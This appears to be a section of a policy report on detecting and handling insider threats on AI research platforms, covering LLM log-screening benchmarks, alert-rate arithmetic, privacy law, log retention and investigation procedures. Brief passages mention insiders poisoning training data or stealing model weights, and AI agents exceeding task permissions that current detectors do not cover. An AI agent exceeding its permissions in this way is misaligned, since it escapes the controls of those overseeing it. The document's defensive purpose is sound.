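Language models can read logs without first learning from examples of attacks, which would help an operator that has never had a known case. Flynt tested ten models on 51 simulated days of records, more than 96 per cent of which were harmless. Before any insider started misbehaving, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. It later identified the malicious insider just as the others did, so a ranking based only on attacks found would not have shown this difference.

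For people under suspicion, the most important result was that eight of the ten models treated the victim of a stolen account as a suspect. In the simulation, the malicious insider telephones a colleague called Chris, and 17 minutes later someone logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar computer on a home network. All ten models connected the call to the login, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared Chris, because he had been working normally on his usual devices the same day. An analyst should check for such activity before accusing any account holder. Flynt ran one simulation with three insiders, and newer models may do better, but the eight models that made this mistake came from several companies.

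In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) use one model to turn each group of ten log entries into a list of risk indicators, and another to check the sequence of lists for signs of an attack. On the CERT dataset, the best combination of models raised the F1 score by 11.4 percentage points over the previous leading method of this kind, which had caught every attack but produced too many false alarms.

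They also tried the system with and without similar past activity by the same user. This history mainly helped the weaker model, and the stronger one did about as well without it. If that held on real platforms, the lack of a baseline for new users would matter less. But all the test records came from the 99 simulated insiders, and 46 per cent of those records contained malicious activity. Because the test included no honest users, it cannot show how many of them the system would flag.

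When a model explains why it flagged someone, the analyst should use the explanation to find the relevant log entries and judge the user on those. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found mixed results for such explanations across models and repeated runs. Evidence that supported an explanation in one version of a small detector held up in only one of three retrained versions.

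### A year of alerts on a platform with 1,000 users

A platform with 1,000 users and 250 working days a year has 250,000 user-days, and each one could produce a false alarm. The table assumes that nearly all users are honest, that false alarms are independent, and that an analyst takes two hours to resolve each one.

| False alarm rate per user per day | False alarms a year | Staff hours a year | Chance that an honest user triggers one during a 60-day stay |
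|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 250 | 500 | 6% |
| 1% | 2,500 | 5,000 | 45% |

Even a rate of 1 per cent would keep about three full-time analysts busy and put nearly half of all visitors under suspicion at some point.

If there is also one malicious insider who is active for 20 days, with a 5 per cent chance of detection each day, the chance of escaping detection throughout is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The operator therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of catching the insider. The chance of detection takes 14 days to pass one half, and the insider would have taken a small dataset long before then. An insider who needs only one day has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

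At the 0.1 per cent rate, and with one such insider a year, the operator would investigate about 390 false alarms for each insider it caught. Screening tests for bad intent fail for the same mathematical reason. Monitoring has an advantage over an interview, however, because an alert points to a particular action that the analyst can check.

Lowering the alert threshold catches more insiders but adds many hours of work. If raising the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent doubled the daily chance of detection to 10 per cent, the operator would catch the insider 88 per cent of the time. It would also spend another 4,500 hours a year, or about 19,000 hours for each extra insider caught.

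The 5 per cent figure may be too high. Google's analysts audited about 0.01 per cent of staff a day and reached 20 to 27 per cent of the attackers in two weeks, equivalent to a chance of 2 or 3 per cent each working day. The calculation also treats each day as an independent chance of detection, although some insiders are harder to detect than others. If half of them had a 10 per cent daily chance of detection and the other half had none because their theft looked like their normal work, the average would still be 5 per cent, but the operator would catch only 44 per cent within 20 days and never more than half, however long it waited.

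Suppliers' figures can mislead an operator who does not ask what they count. Facade's lowest false alarm rate was 0.0003 per cent, but that was per event, and a person generates many events a day. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that a company with 10 million events a day would get 10,000 alerts a day from a system with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

### Who should judge an alert

Official guidance recommends that several departments judge alerts together. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, updated on 9 September 2026 for the first time since 2020, sets out four steps: defining the threat, detecting and identifying it, assessing it, and managing it. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guide recommends a group with members from physical security, human resources, information technology, legal and privacy teams. In January, CISA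 had published separate advice on assembling such a team. Inside Privacy considers that advice relevant well beyond the critical infrastructure it was written for.

A group that mixes security analysts with other staff, such as human resources, can resolve alerts that an analyst alone cannot. Human resources may know that someone is opening unfamiliar files because they changed teams last week. For a temporary user, the project lead and the home institution have that knowledge, so a research platform needs a contact on the project and another at the institution who can answer factual questions quickly. The project lead should not decide how an alert is resolved, because of the same conflict of interest that weakens vetting by project leads.

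Companies that hold US classified contracts must by law do some of this. In 2026 their regulator, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, wrote to remind them that an insider threat programme must gather, combine and report relevant warning signs (DCSA, 2026). Most university platforms have no such duty and can choose what to collect.

Security Today reports that the updated CISA guide covers some harms particular to AI research, including insiders who poison training data, alter a model's parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI tools. The guide also cites research in which the average insider incident took 81 days to contain, which is most of a three-month stay. However, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), it does not cover risks from AI agents that work with their users' permissions.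 Google's detector does not cover agents either, because it compares people with their colleagues and an agent has none. For now, an operator would have to rely on fixed rules for agents, such as an alert when one tries to exceed the permissions for its task.

### What to tune and what to leave unmonitored

The operator can set the threshold separately for each access tier. On the example platform, 30 users can alter unreleased models or copy their weights. A false alarm rate of 1 per cent for those 30 and 0.1 per cent for the other 970 would produce about 320 false alarms a year, which would take about 640 hours to review. Using the more sensitive 1 per cent setting for everyone would take nearly eight times as long.

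Alerts for different harms should also require different amounts of evidence. Waiting for two or more warning signs makes sense for snooping, since one odd file access proves little. But Flynt's careless insider made a single mistake, leaving a password or key in some code, and a rule that required two signs would never have caught it. The software should report an exposed key or an attempt to move weights immediately, even if nothing else looks wrong.

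Analysts often silence a recurring false alarm by adding an exception to the rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied shared collections of detection rules and found that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Many depend on a file's name or location, and an ordinary program could qualify for 64 per cent of those if it had the right filename. On a platform with temporary users, the operator can set each exception to expire when the project that needed it ends. The operator should also record whether each alert was real, harmless or false, as the reviewers in *ADR* did, because it cannot otherwise tell which rules are worth keeping.

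Some records are intrusive to collect and also poor evidence. Google excludes personal accounts, general web browsing and private meetings from Facade, which uses records of who opened a document, not the document's contents. A research platform could exclude the same things. It could also skip routine review of prompts to public models, since users can query those elsewhere, and concentrate on unreleased models and those without safeguards. Unusual working hours are a bad trigger for alerts. Google checks that Facade does not flag certain categories of employees disproportionately, and a platform could run the same check for remote and foreign users.

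The operator need not generate alerts from every record it keeps. Door entries, for example, produce mostly noise on a normal day, but they can help an investigator after an incident, as cameras did when OpenAI found a hidden recorder.

The tone of users' messages is the clearest candidate for exclusion from monitoring. In Flynt's simulation, the disgruntled employee wrote sarcastic messages while the malicious one deliberately kept a neutral tone, and two of the ten models detected the change in the disgruntled employee but missed the one in the malicious employee. On a real platform, scoring users' mood would mostly identify tired students and people annoyed about the job queue.

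## What monitoring costs in privacy and how to reduce the cost

Monitoring gives an operator a detailed record of its users' work, even if it never scores their moods. On an AI research platform, this record can include what users asked a model, when they asked it, and whom they wrote to. The staff who review alerts may be able to read all of it, and so may anyone who breaks into the logs.

### What a record of research exposes

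A researcher who uses a model to plan an experiment types in the hypothesis, the method and the early results, often months before publication. Someone who reads those prompts could publish first or file a patent. On a company's platform, that person may work for a competitor of the researcher's employer.

Prompts can also contain other people's data. If a medical researcher pastes a patient's record into a prompt to fix a coding error, the log holds a copy of that record. The patient agreed to take part in a study and probably never expected a security team to read the data. The log may have weaker protection than the original database.

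Logs also record private activity. Visitors may use the operator's laptop to write to their families, book a doctor's appointment or apply for their next job, which many people on three-month placements have to do almost as soon as they arrive. A list of the websites they visit can reveal an illness or a religion even if nobody reads the pages.

Some users contact journalists, regulators or politicians because they think the operator is doing something wrong. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration began secretly monitoring the computers of scientists it suspected of leaking companies' confidential information. Several had complained to Congress that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The software captured their screens and their private emails to congressional staff, lawyers and journalists. A contractor later put about 80,000 pages of related documents on a public website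 by mistake. An inspector general concluded in 2014 that the agency had reasonable concerns about leaks, but should have considered beforehand whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate.

Outside evaluators have the sharpest conflict, because they are investigating the organisation that records them. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's laptops. An operator with full logs of such machines could read draft findings and see which employees had talked to the evaluators. It could then fix only the weakness they were testing, or question the employees. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, but an employee who thinks it possible may say less in an interview.

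### Why visitors have more to lose

A permanent employee who objects to monitoring can complain to a union or human resources and keep their job while the complaint is decided, but a visitor's placement may end before then. The operator also controls the access the visitor needs to finish a thesis or funded project, and sometimes the reference for their next job. A foreign researcher who loses the placement could also lose their visa.

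Many visitors also owe confidentiality to someone else. An academic may be working with a rival company, and a contractor may serve several clients. If the operator records everything on these visitors' accounts, the visitors may have to either break that confidentiality or do less of their work on the platform.

### European law on monitoring

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone whose personal data an organisation uses, so a visitor has the same basic rights as an employee. Britain kept a similar law after leaving the EU. For monitoring, three requirements matter most:

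- **Necessity:** the operator must not collect personal data if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.
- **Proportionality:** the benefit must justify the intrusion.
- **Notice:** the operator must tell people what it collects, why, for how long and who will receive it.

An operator worried about stolen model weights can record transfers out of the storage that holds them. Reading everybody's prompts would add little protection against theft, so it would be hard to defend as necessary. Before starting systematic monitoring, an operator will usually have to write an assessment of the risks to the people it monitors.

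In the leading human rights case, Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Romania, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer clients, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for eight days and then accused him of using the account privately. When he denied it, managers showed him a 45-page transcript of messages to and from his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

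Romania's courts upheld the dismissal, and in 2016 a smaller panel of the European court found no violation of Bărbulescu's rights. The Grand Chamber disagreed in September 2017, by eleven votes to six. It held that the Romanian courts had failed to ask whether the company had warned him beforehand, how far it had intruded, what specific reason it had for monitoring him, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The ruling did not forbid employers to monitor messages.

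In the Bărbulescu judgment, the company had told staff that it had dismissed a colleague for private use of the internet, the telephone and the photocopier, but the judges did not accept this as notice that managers might read people's messages. Similarly, a rule that an account is "for research only" would not give users adequate notice that analysts can read their prompts. The Romanian courts had also mentioned possible damage to the company's computers to justify the monitoring, although nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had put them at risk. An operator therefore needs a more specific reason for monitoring users than "security".

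The Bărbulescu judgment binds governments, which must ensure that their courts protect people from employers. The judges awarded Bărbulescu no compensation for distress because they considered their finding of a violation sufficient.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance counts contractors and volunteers as workers, so it should cover most temporary users. The regulator expects organisations to choose the least intrusive method that works and to remember that people have a stronger claim to privacy at home, where many remote users log in. It accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as when warning workers would make a suspected crime harder to detect, and expects senior managers to authorise it.

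Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from physical or behavioural data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. On that reading, the ban doesn't cover software that scores the wording of a message, but an operator would still have to show under the GDPR that it needed the scores.

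### The looser American position

American federal law gives users much less protection. According to FindLaw, the main framework is still the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which predates most business use of the internet. Biometric Update's *Digital surveillance tools are reshaping workplace privacy, GAO warns* explains that the act restricts secret interception of messages but does not cover most keystroke logging, location tracking or productivity scoring. The Trump administration also withdrew or paused earlier federal guidance on reducing the harm from workplace surveillance.

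New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of monitoring, get their acknowledgment and display a notice at work, according to Fisher Phillips' *Maine sets new restrictions on workplace monitoring and surveillance*. Connecticut and Delaware also rely mainly on notice.

Maine's workplace surveillance law took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Bernstein Shur's *Maine enacts law to protect workers from employer surveillance*. Employers there must tell applicants about surveillance at the interview and remind staff in writing every year. The interview notice suits temporary users better than the yearly one. Workers can refuse to install tracking software on their own devices. In *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States in Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*, the employment lawyers Gilligan, Silver and colleagues think the law covers contract workers, but doubt that it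 protects people from every consequence of refusing. An employer might still bar them from using a personal phone for work. Fines run from $100 to $500 per violation, which would hardly affect a large AI company unless the state counted each worker as a separate violation.

California's governor signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One bars employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

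Another California measure, Assembly Bill 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) covers tools that collect communications and does not limit the ban to physical data, so it appears to forbid scoring messages for emotion, which the European ban allows. California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted. AB 1883 applies to the University of California as well as to companies, exempts some defence and aviation work, and sets penalties of up to $500 per violation.

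It is less clear whether these laws protect a visiting fellow. Assembly Bill 1883 protects employees but defines "employ" broadly enough to include permitting someone to work. A court might decide that an unpaid fellow who works under the operator's direction counts as an employee, but a remote academic who only rents computing time probably does not. An operator can avoid the question by giving every user the same protection.

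### Consent and responsibility for a visitor's data

Operators often ask users to tick a box agreeing to monitoring. Under European law, consent is valid only if a person can refuse without suffering for it, but a visitor who refuses usually gets no access. For this reason, the UK regulator considers consent a poor basis for monitoring workers. Consent is also a poor basis for security because users can withdraw it at any time, including just before a planned theft.

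A company can instead rely on its legitimate interest in protecting the platform, if it has weighed that interest against users' rights. A public university will often rely on its public task. Neither basis requires the user's agreement, although users can still object and ask the operator to justify the monitoring. The tick box then serves as proof that the user has seen the notice.

The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is legally responsible for it. For security logs, this is normally the operator, even if someone else pays the visitor. For research data in the visitor's files, it is usually the home institution, and the operator stores the data on its behalf. If an analyst opens a prompt that contains a patient's record, the operator becomes responsible for that use of the record too.

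When the operator sends log entries to a visitor's home institution, the institution becomes responsible for its copy. If the two plan the monitoring together, they share responsibility, and the visitor can make a claim against either. They should agree on who answers requests and who reports a leak before the visitor arrives, because a short stay may not leave time to negotiate.

### What monitoring does to the people monitored

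Most research on the effects of monitoring concerns ordinary jobs. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined results from 73 groups totalling 17,512 people. Monitoring was associated with higher stress, with a correlation of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce and stress followed a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Stress was higher whatever the purpose of the monitoring.

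The overall effect on performance was close to zero (0.05), and the margin of error included zero. In this early version, performance on assigned tasks was slightly better under monitoring (a correlation of 0.11). The version the team published in 2023 covered 94 groups and 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and again found more stress under monitoring.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined data from 70 groups and found smaller effects. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01 with performance. The two teams probably used many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

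Most of these employers measured how hard people worked, and many of the field studies took place in call centres. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues think such experiments understate the effects of monitoring in a real job. A security log that nobody reads until a large transfer sets off an alert may cause less stress than a count of keystrokes, but neither meta-analysis tested this on visiting researchers.

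Monitoring may even encourage rule-breaking. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees admitted to more unapproved breaks, theft of office equipment and damage to property. Employers may have introduced monitoring because staff were already misbehaving, so the team also ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half that they were under electronic surveillance and gave everyone a chance to cheat, and those who had been told cheated more.

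Thiel and colleagues think that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct and see whoever is watching as responsible instead. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated, but the team's article for managers does not report how much weaker. Siegel and colleagues found a small average correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and misconduct across many studies.

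*Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) reports an experiment in which online workers misbehaved less after reading about an organisation's values or its ethics code. Telling them about monitoring as well largely cancelled that benefit.

Targeted checks can work, though. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment in which a company paid 768 telephone fundraisers bonuses for pledges and called some donors to confirm them. When the company made these checks look rarer than they were, many employees invented more pledges. Many others stayed honest, and how employees felt the company treated them helped explain the difference. Thiel and colleagues also accept that monitoring has reduced theft by restaurant staff.

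The difference may depend on how closely a check targets a particular offence. Calling donors exposes invented pledges and almost nothing else, while general surveillance covers a person's whole working day. That favours narrow records of data leaving a platform over broad records of what people do. None of these experiments involved anything as serious as stealing model weights, so a small rise in petty cheating does not show that monitoring would lead a researcher to steal them.

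Being open about monitoring seems to reduce its harm. GAO's *Digital Surveillance* (2025) reports that monitoring can make workers feel safer or more anxious, depending partly on how open employers are about what they collect. The report draws on 122 studies and interviews with 11 organisations, according to HR Dive.

### The security case for keeping records

Users also lose when an operator cannot detect theft or sabotage. A doctoral student can lose months of thesis work to a teammate's sabotage. After the UK Biobank leaks, honest researchers also lost access. The volunteers whose records appeared for sale had no say in how closely anyone monitored the people using those records.

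Good records can also clear an innocent person, such as the holder of a stolen account. Without records, an operator might have to suspend a whole project because it could not tell which member was responsible for misuse. An operator that can detect misuse later may also be willing to admit people after lighter checks that don't ask about their families, debts and foreign contacts.

These are strong reasons to record logins, file access and transfers, but much weaker reasons to read prompts at random or keep every record forever. An operator can meet most of the security need while limiting who can link a record to a name, and when.

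### A log policy for 1,000 users

The policy below is for the example platform, which has 1,000 users at a time and about 4,000 over a year. Its periods and thresholds are judgements, and no trial has compared them with alternatives.

The platform gives each user a random code for the whole stay and shows analysts that code instead of a name, along with the project type and access tier. The data protection officer keeps the list that matches codes to names. Each user has the same code on all the platform's systems, so an analyst can still see that the same person copied files on Monday and compressed them on Tuesday. European law still treats these records as personal data, and on a four-person project an analyst may guess who is who.

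When analysts can't see a user's name, they lose some context, such as the fact that the user changed projects last week. The data protection officer can pass an analyst's factual question to the user's supervisor without telling the analyst who the user is.

**Revealing a user's identity takes two people**, one from the security team and one from outside it, neither of whom works on the user's project. They record their reason before they open the list of identities. At the alert settings suggested earlier, the platform would produce about 320 false alarms a year. If analysts could close three-quarters of them without learning the user's name, the pair would reveal identities for the other 80. If each case took both people 20 minutes, the total would be about 53 hours of staff time a year.

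Requiring a second person to approve revealing a user's name causes delays. In two hours, someone could move 9 gigabytes over a 10-megabit-per-second connection, enough for a sensitive dataset. The security team should therefore be able to pause a transfer using only the user's code, before anyone learns the name. As with any two-person approval, the second person may agree too readily.

**Set retention periods.** The operator deletes records automatically on a published schedule, and suspends deletion only for records relevant to an open investigation.

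| Record | Kept for | What the operator can no longer investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | 30 days | Misuse of a model that nobody flagged within a month |
| Logins, jobs and files opened | 12 months after the user leaves | Snooping that comes to light later |
| Data leaving the platform | 24 months after the user leaves | Theft that comes to light later still |
| Signed changes to shared models and datasets | As long as anyone uses them | Tampering in models that nobody uses any more |
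| Details of false alarms | 90 days, then only a total | A pattern across several dismissed alerts |

The operator needs to keep records of transfers longer than records of opened files because a theft can go unnoticed for 19 months, as Linwei Ding's did. By then the operator would have deleted the list of files that a three-month visitor had opened, but would still have the record of transfers. However, it would also hold transfer records on about 8,000 former users at any time, nearly all of them honest.

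**A person may read a user's prompts only for a reason on a published list.** Such reasons include a scan that finds an apparent request for help with a weapon, an attempt to move model weights, or a complaint that names a specific act. A sense that the user seems odd is not enough. The analyst reads the relevant conversation first and needs a new reason to open others. Software can scan prompts for signs of misuse, but this is also monitoring, so the notice should mention it.

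The operator gives up a small chance of stumbling on misuse that the software missed. Suppose the 150 people who can use unreleased models each send 100 prompts a day for 250 working days, and 20 of the resulting 3.75 million prompts are harmful. Someone who read 1,000 prompts at random would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the harmful ones.

The operator should publish a list of contacts whose messages it will not record or search, including regulators, lawyers, unions, elected representatives and its own complaints officer. It can't list every journalist, so it should also promise not to search logs to identify anyone who reported wrongdoing. The monitoring notice should advise users to contact these people from their own device and network, since even a record of a visit to a regulator's website could expose them.

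Legal protection for visitors who become whistleblowers is uneven. The EU's whistleblowing directive covers employees, contractors, volunteers, and paid or unpaid trainees. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report serious risks, but it may not cover a fellow paid by another institution. The operator can extend the same protection to everyone by contract.

A thief could use a protected channel to send out data. A limit of 10 megabytes per message would block model weights and large datasets, but not a written description of a training method. The operator has to accept that risk, because it can't promise not to inspect messages to a regulator and then inspect them.

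Outside evaluators also need privacy for their notes, drafts and interviews. They can keep these on their own institution's systems, while the operator records only the time and size of each transfer. If someone has to check the contents for trade secrets before publication, the evaluator and the operator can agree on a reviewer who does not work on the models being assessed. Storing the material outside the operator's systems makes the operator less likely to notice an evaluator copying a secret into their notes. Weaknesses in the evaluator's own security could also expose the notes, as METR's 2026 incidents show.

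Each year the operator publishes how many times staff searched the logs, read prompts and revealed identities, and how many of those cases involved misconduct. The search software keeps the count, so an analyst who looks up a former partner can't leave that search out. Someone outside the security team compares the count with the recorded reasons for access.

Publishing the number of users whose identities analysts have revealed gives a thief very little help, although a figure of one for a small group could alert a suspect to an investigation. To reduce this risk, the operator can merge small groups and delay the figures until the cases have closed. It should still report evaluators and other temporary users separately from permanent staff where the numbers allow. Evaluators would have good reason to question a rate of 10 per cent for them and 2 per cent for everyone else.

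## Responding to a warning, ending access and testing the programme

Once an analyst has a good reason to learn a user's name, the operator has to find out what happened quickly enough to stop a thief, but without treating an honest visitor like a thief. The operator should decide who will make each decision before the first case arises, because a week's delay takes up a twelfth of a three-month visit.

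### From the first alert to a decision

The time limits below are judgements, chosen so that an innocent visitor waits no more than five working days.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Look for an innocent explanation | Security analyst | Same working day |
| Preserve records | Security analyst | One hour |
| Narrow access | Security manager on duty | One hour if weights or personal data are moving, otherwise one day |
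| Contact the home institution | Case manager from outside the security team and the project | Two working days |
| Interview the user | Case manager and a colleague | Three working days |
| Decide | Three people who have not worked on the case | Five working days |
| Refer to the police | The operator's senior lawyer | At any point, and immediately if someone is in danger |

If a suspicious transfer is still running, the analyst should pause it before looking for an explanation.

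Most cases should end at the first step, in which the analyst writes down the act that needs explaining, such as a 40-gigabyte transfer on Tuesday night, then checks the work plan and asks the supervisor. Innocent explanations are common even when the warning is genuine. After the tip that its data was for sale, UK Biobank reviewed more than 160 online listings, and the great majority offered only publicly downloadable statistics or help with analysis.

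The analyst preserves records by suspending automatic deletion and copying the logs to storage that neither the user nor their team can change. The operator needs to know in advance where its logs are. UK Biobank had to get archived logs from the company that supplies its platform, and its committee warned that these logs might be incomplete.

Narrowing access means pausing only what is in doubt, such as one transfer or access to one dataset, so that the user can continue other work. The operator can tell the user, "We have paused this transfer while we check it." If the operator sends the same message for random checks and technical faults, receiving it implies nothing about the user. If an account has been stolen, however, locking all of it protects its owner.

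UK Biobank left its platform open for nine days after the tip, then closed it to everyone at the government's request. In *A message to our participants*, Collins said the suspension was temporary while the charity introduced a limit on file sizes and daily checks of exports. Caixin reported that six months later, an outside company had confirmed the platform was secure, but UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval to reopen it. An operator that can block exports without closing the platform can let people keep analysing data while it repairs the checks.

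The case manager then asks the home institution factual questions, such as whether it approved the work. UK LLC's *Rules for researchers*, which govern a British trusted research environment, require notice of a possible breach to go first to the project's main applicant, with a copy to UK LLC's security team. This is quick and works well for misunderstandings. But under these rules supervisors are responsible for their students' conduct and can lose their own access, so they have a reason to play an incident down. In a serious case, the operator should therefore write to a senior contact outside the project.

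Before the interview, the user receives the question and the relevant records in writing, and may bring a companion. If the lawyer suspects a serious crime, the police should be consulted first, because an interview could prompt someone to destroy evidence.

The three people who decide should ask whether misconduct is more likely than not, then choose a proportionate penalty. The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) lists sensible factors, including intent, the sensitivity of the data, how far it spread, and penalties in similar cases. Users who promptly report and correct an honest mistake may get a lighter penalty. But the shortest standard suspension is four months, which amounts to expulsion for a three-month visitor. Platforms with short-term users also need smaller penalties, such as retraining or two weeks of supervised work.

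Senior managers should hear about a serious case early. UK Biobank opened an incident within an hour of receiving a tip and notified the data protection regulator within the legal limit of 72 hours, but its full board learned of the problem only after a week. Under its new rule, a standing committee of the board must be told within 24 hours.

### When the suspect works elsewhere, is abroad or leaves next week

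An operator can end a visitor's access, but it can't order another institution's employee to attend an interview or hand over a laptop. The agreement with the home institution should therefore require that institution to preserve its own records, make the person available and report the result of any inquiry. The employer decides whether to discipline the person.

Facts are harder to check from a distance. UK Biobank wrote to three Chinese institutions within three days, but then relied heavily on what the project leaders told it. It banned two hospitals before its investigation ended, when it could not explain why a screenshot pointed to their project but the dataset pointed to a different one. A government minister also named the hospitals in Parliament. UK Biobank said it might revisit the ban, but a suspension with a review date would have protected the data equally well without implying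 that it had already reached a finding.

When a suspect is about to leave, the case manager should hold the interview before the last day if possible, finish the inquiry even if the person has left, and send them the result. Letting their access lapse and dropping the matter would help a thief and would not clear an innocent person. The operator cannot stop anyone from travelling, so if there is evidence of a serious crime, the operator's lawyer should call the police that day, as they may have little time to act. Three days before his one-way flight, agents arrested the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder.

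### Steven Hatfill and Wen Ho Lee

Steven Hatfill worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory from 1997 to 1999, according to Courthouse News, and left about two years before someone mailed the anthrax letters. In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called him a "person of interest" without charging him. Louisiana State University, his new employer, dismissed him that September after the Justice Department told it not to use him on work the department funded.

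Prosecutors never charged Hatfill. He sued, accusing officials of violating his privacy by discussing him with reporters, and in June 2008 the government agreed to pay him $2.825 million and $150,000 a year for 20 years. It denied liability, and FBI officials would not say whether the settlement cleared him, according to ABC News' *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million*. Hatfill's employer had acted on the suspicion within weeks, but the Justice Department took six years to formally exonerate him. The New York Times' *Scientist Officially Exonerated in Anthrax Attacks* (2008) reported that it did so that August, citing laboratory access records among other evidence. By then the investigators believed that Bruce Ivins was responsible.

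Wen Ho Lee, a computer scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, broke the rules. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, amid press reports that China had obtained American warhead secrets. Prosecutors later charged him with 59 counts over copied files, and he spent about nine months in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, prosecutors dropped the rest, and the judge apologised for his treatment.

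Lee said he had copied the files as a backup to help him work as a consultant after he left. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) notes that no court has found that he gave secrets to China. His case shows why an operator should judge each allegation separately, because a fellow who admits copying a file against the rules has not admitted to spying.

### Four safeguards for the accused

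The treatment of Hatfill and Lee suggests four protections.

1. **A stated reason.** Hatfill could not rebut a label. The operator should tell the user which act it is examining, when it happened and which rule it may have broken.
2. **A chance to answer.** The user sees the relevant records and replies before anyone decides the case. Only the temporary pause comes first.
3. **An appeal.** Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it within five working days.
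4. **No lasting mark without a finding.** If the suspicion proves unfounded, the operator tells everyone who heard about it, restores the lost time and does not mention the matter in a reference.

Giving a reason may alert a real thief, but the thief can do much less with the warning once the operator has saved the records and narrowed access. If security staff still object, the operator's lawyer could allow a delay of a few days.

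Appeals correct mistakes, as they did for 22 people whom the FBI's check had wrongly barred from work with dangerous germs. At the UK Data Service, users can appeal to the director by showing that the decision was factually wrong or the penalty disproportionate. But the director can also increase the penalty, which could deter an innocent person from appealing. The director also cannot overturn a penalty that the data's owner imposed.

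Reviewers should also be independent. UK Biobank's general counsel helped to run its response, then served as secretary to the committee that reviewed it. The committee hired an outside risk expert and criticised UK Biobank, but the campaign group medConfidential called the committee's report "neither comprehensive nor forensic".

Penalties on a whole institution need particular care. The UK Data Service can suspend an institution for five years if one of its researchers shares the most sensitive data with unauthorised users. UK Biobank will restore access only where both the institution and the project comply with its rules, according to its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* Such penalties encourage universities to supervise their staff, but they also punish colleagues who did nothing wrong and may encourage a department to hide an incident.

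### Should platforms share adverse records?

An organisation that keeps its concerns private can pass a dangerous person to the next one. Bunn and Sagan describe the case of Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. He had openly defended suicide bombers, but all his formal evaluations were positive. The Army kept more detailed files only locally and destroyed them when someone moved. Officers at his previous post knew that he would soon be somebody else's problem, which soldiers called being "packaged for export". A host who lets a suspected student's placement lapse without sharing the concern creates much the same risk.

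The UK Data Service can notify other data services and research funders of a breach involving its most sensitive data, even a procedural one such as logging in from an unsuitable place. This stops a serious offender from moving to another service, but it also passes on any mistaken findings of a breach.

Suppose a platform flags 41 people a year, one of whom is malicious. If it shared every flag with nine other platforms, and they all acted on it, 40 innocent people would lose access to ten platforms instead of one. If it instead shared only formal findings, and its panel found against 80 per cent of malicious people and 2 per cent of innocent ones, it would share an average of 0.8 correct findings and 0.8 wrong ones a year. These rates are invented, but wrong findings can easily be as common as correct ones when nearly everyone under suspicion is innocent.

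Platforms should share a finding against a user only if the user did not contest it or it survived an appeal. Each record should describe the act and expire after a fixed period, such as three years, and the user should be able to have errors corrected. The receiving platform should still make its own decision. A simpler method, which needs no shared database, is for applicants to declare any past removal and let the new operator ask the old one about it. Operators can share information about methods of attack more freely because it need not identify anyone. UK Biobank told three other research databases that the listings mentioned them.

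### The last day

Access should end automatically on the last day unless someone approves an extension. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* lists closing accounts after termination as standard practice, but even a good record leaves gaps. If 2,000 people leave a platform each year and the operator closes 98 per cent of their accounts on time, it misses 40. How many are open at once depends on how often somebody checks:

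| Check for missed accounts | Average delay | Open at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 days | About 2 |
| Yearly | 6 months | About 20 |
| Never | No limit | 120 after three years |

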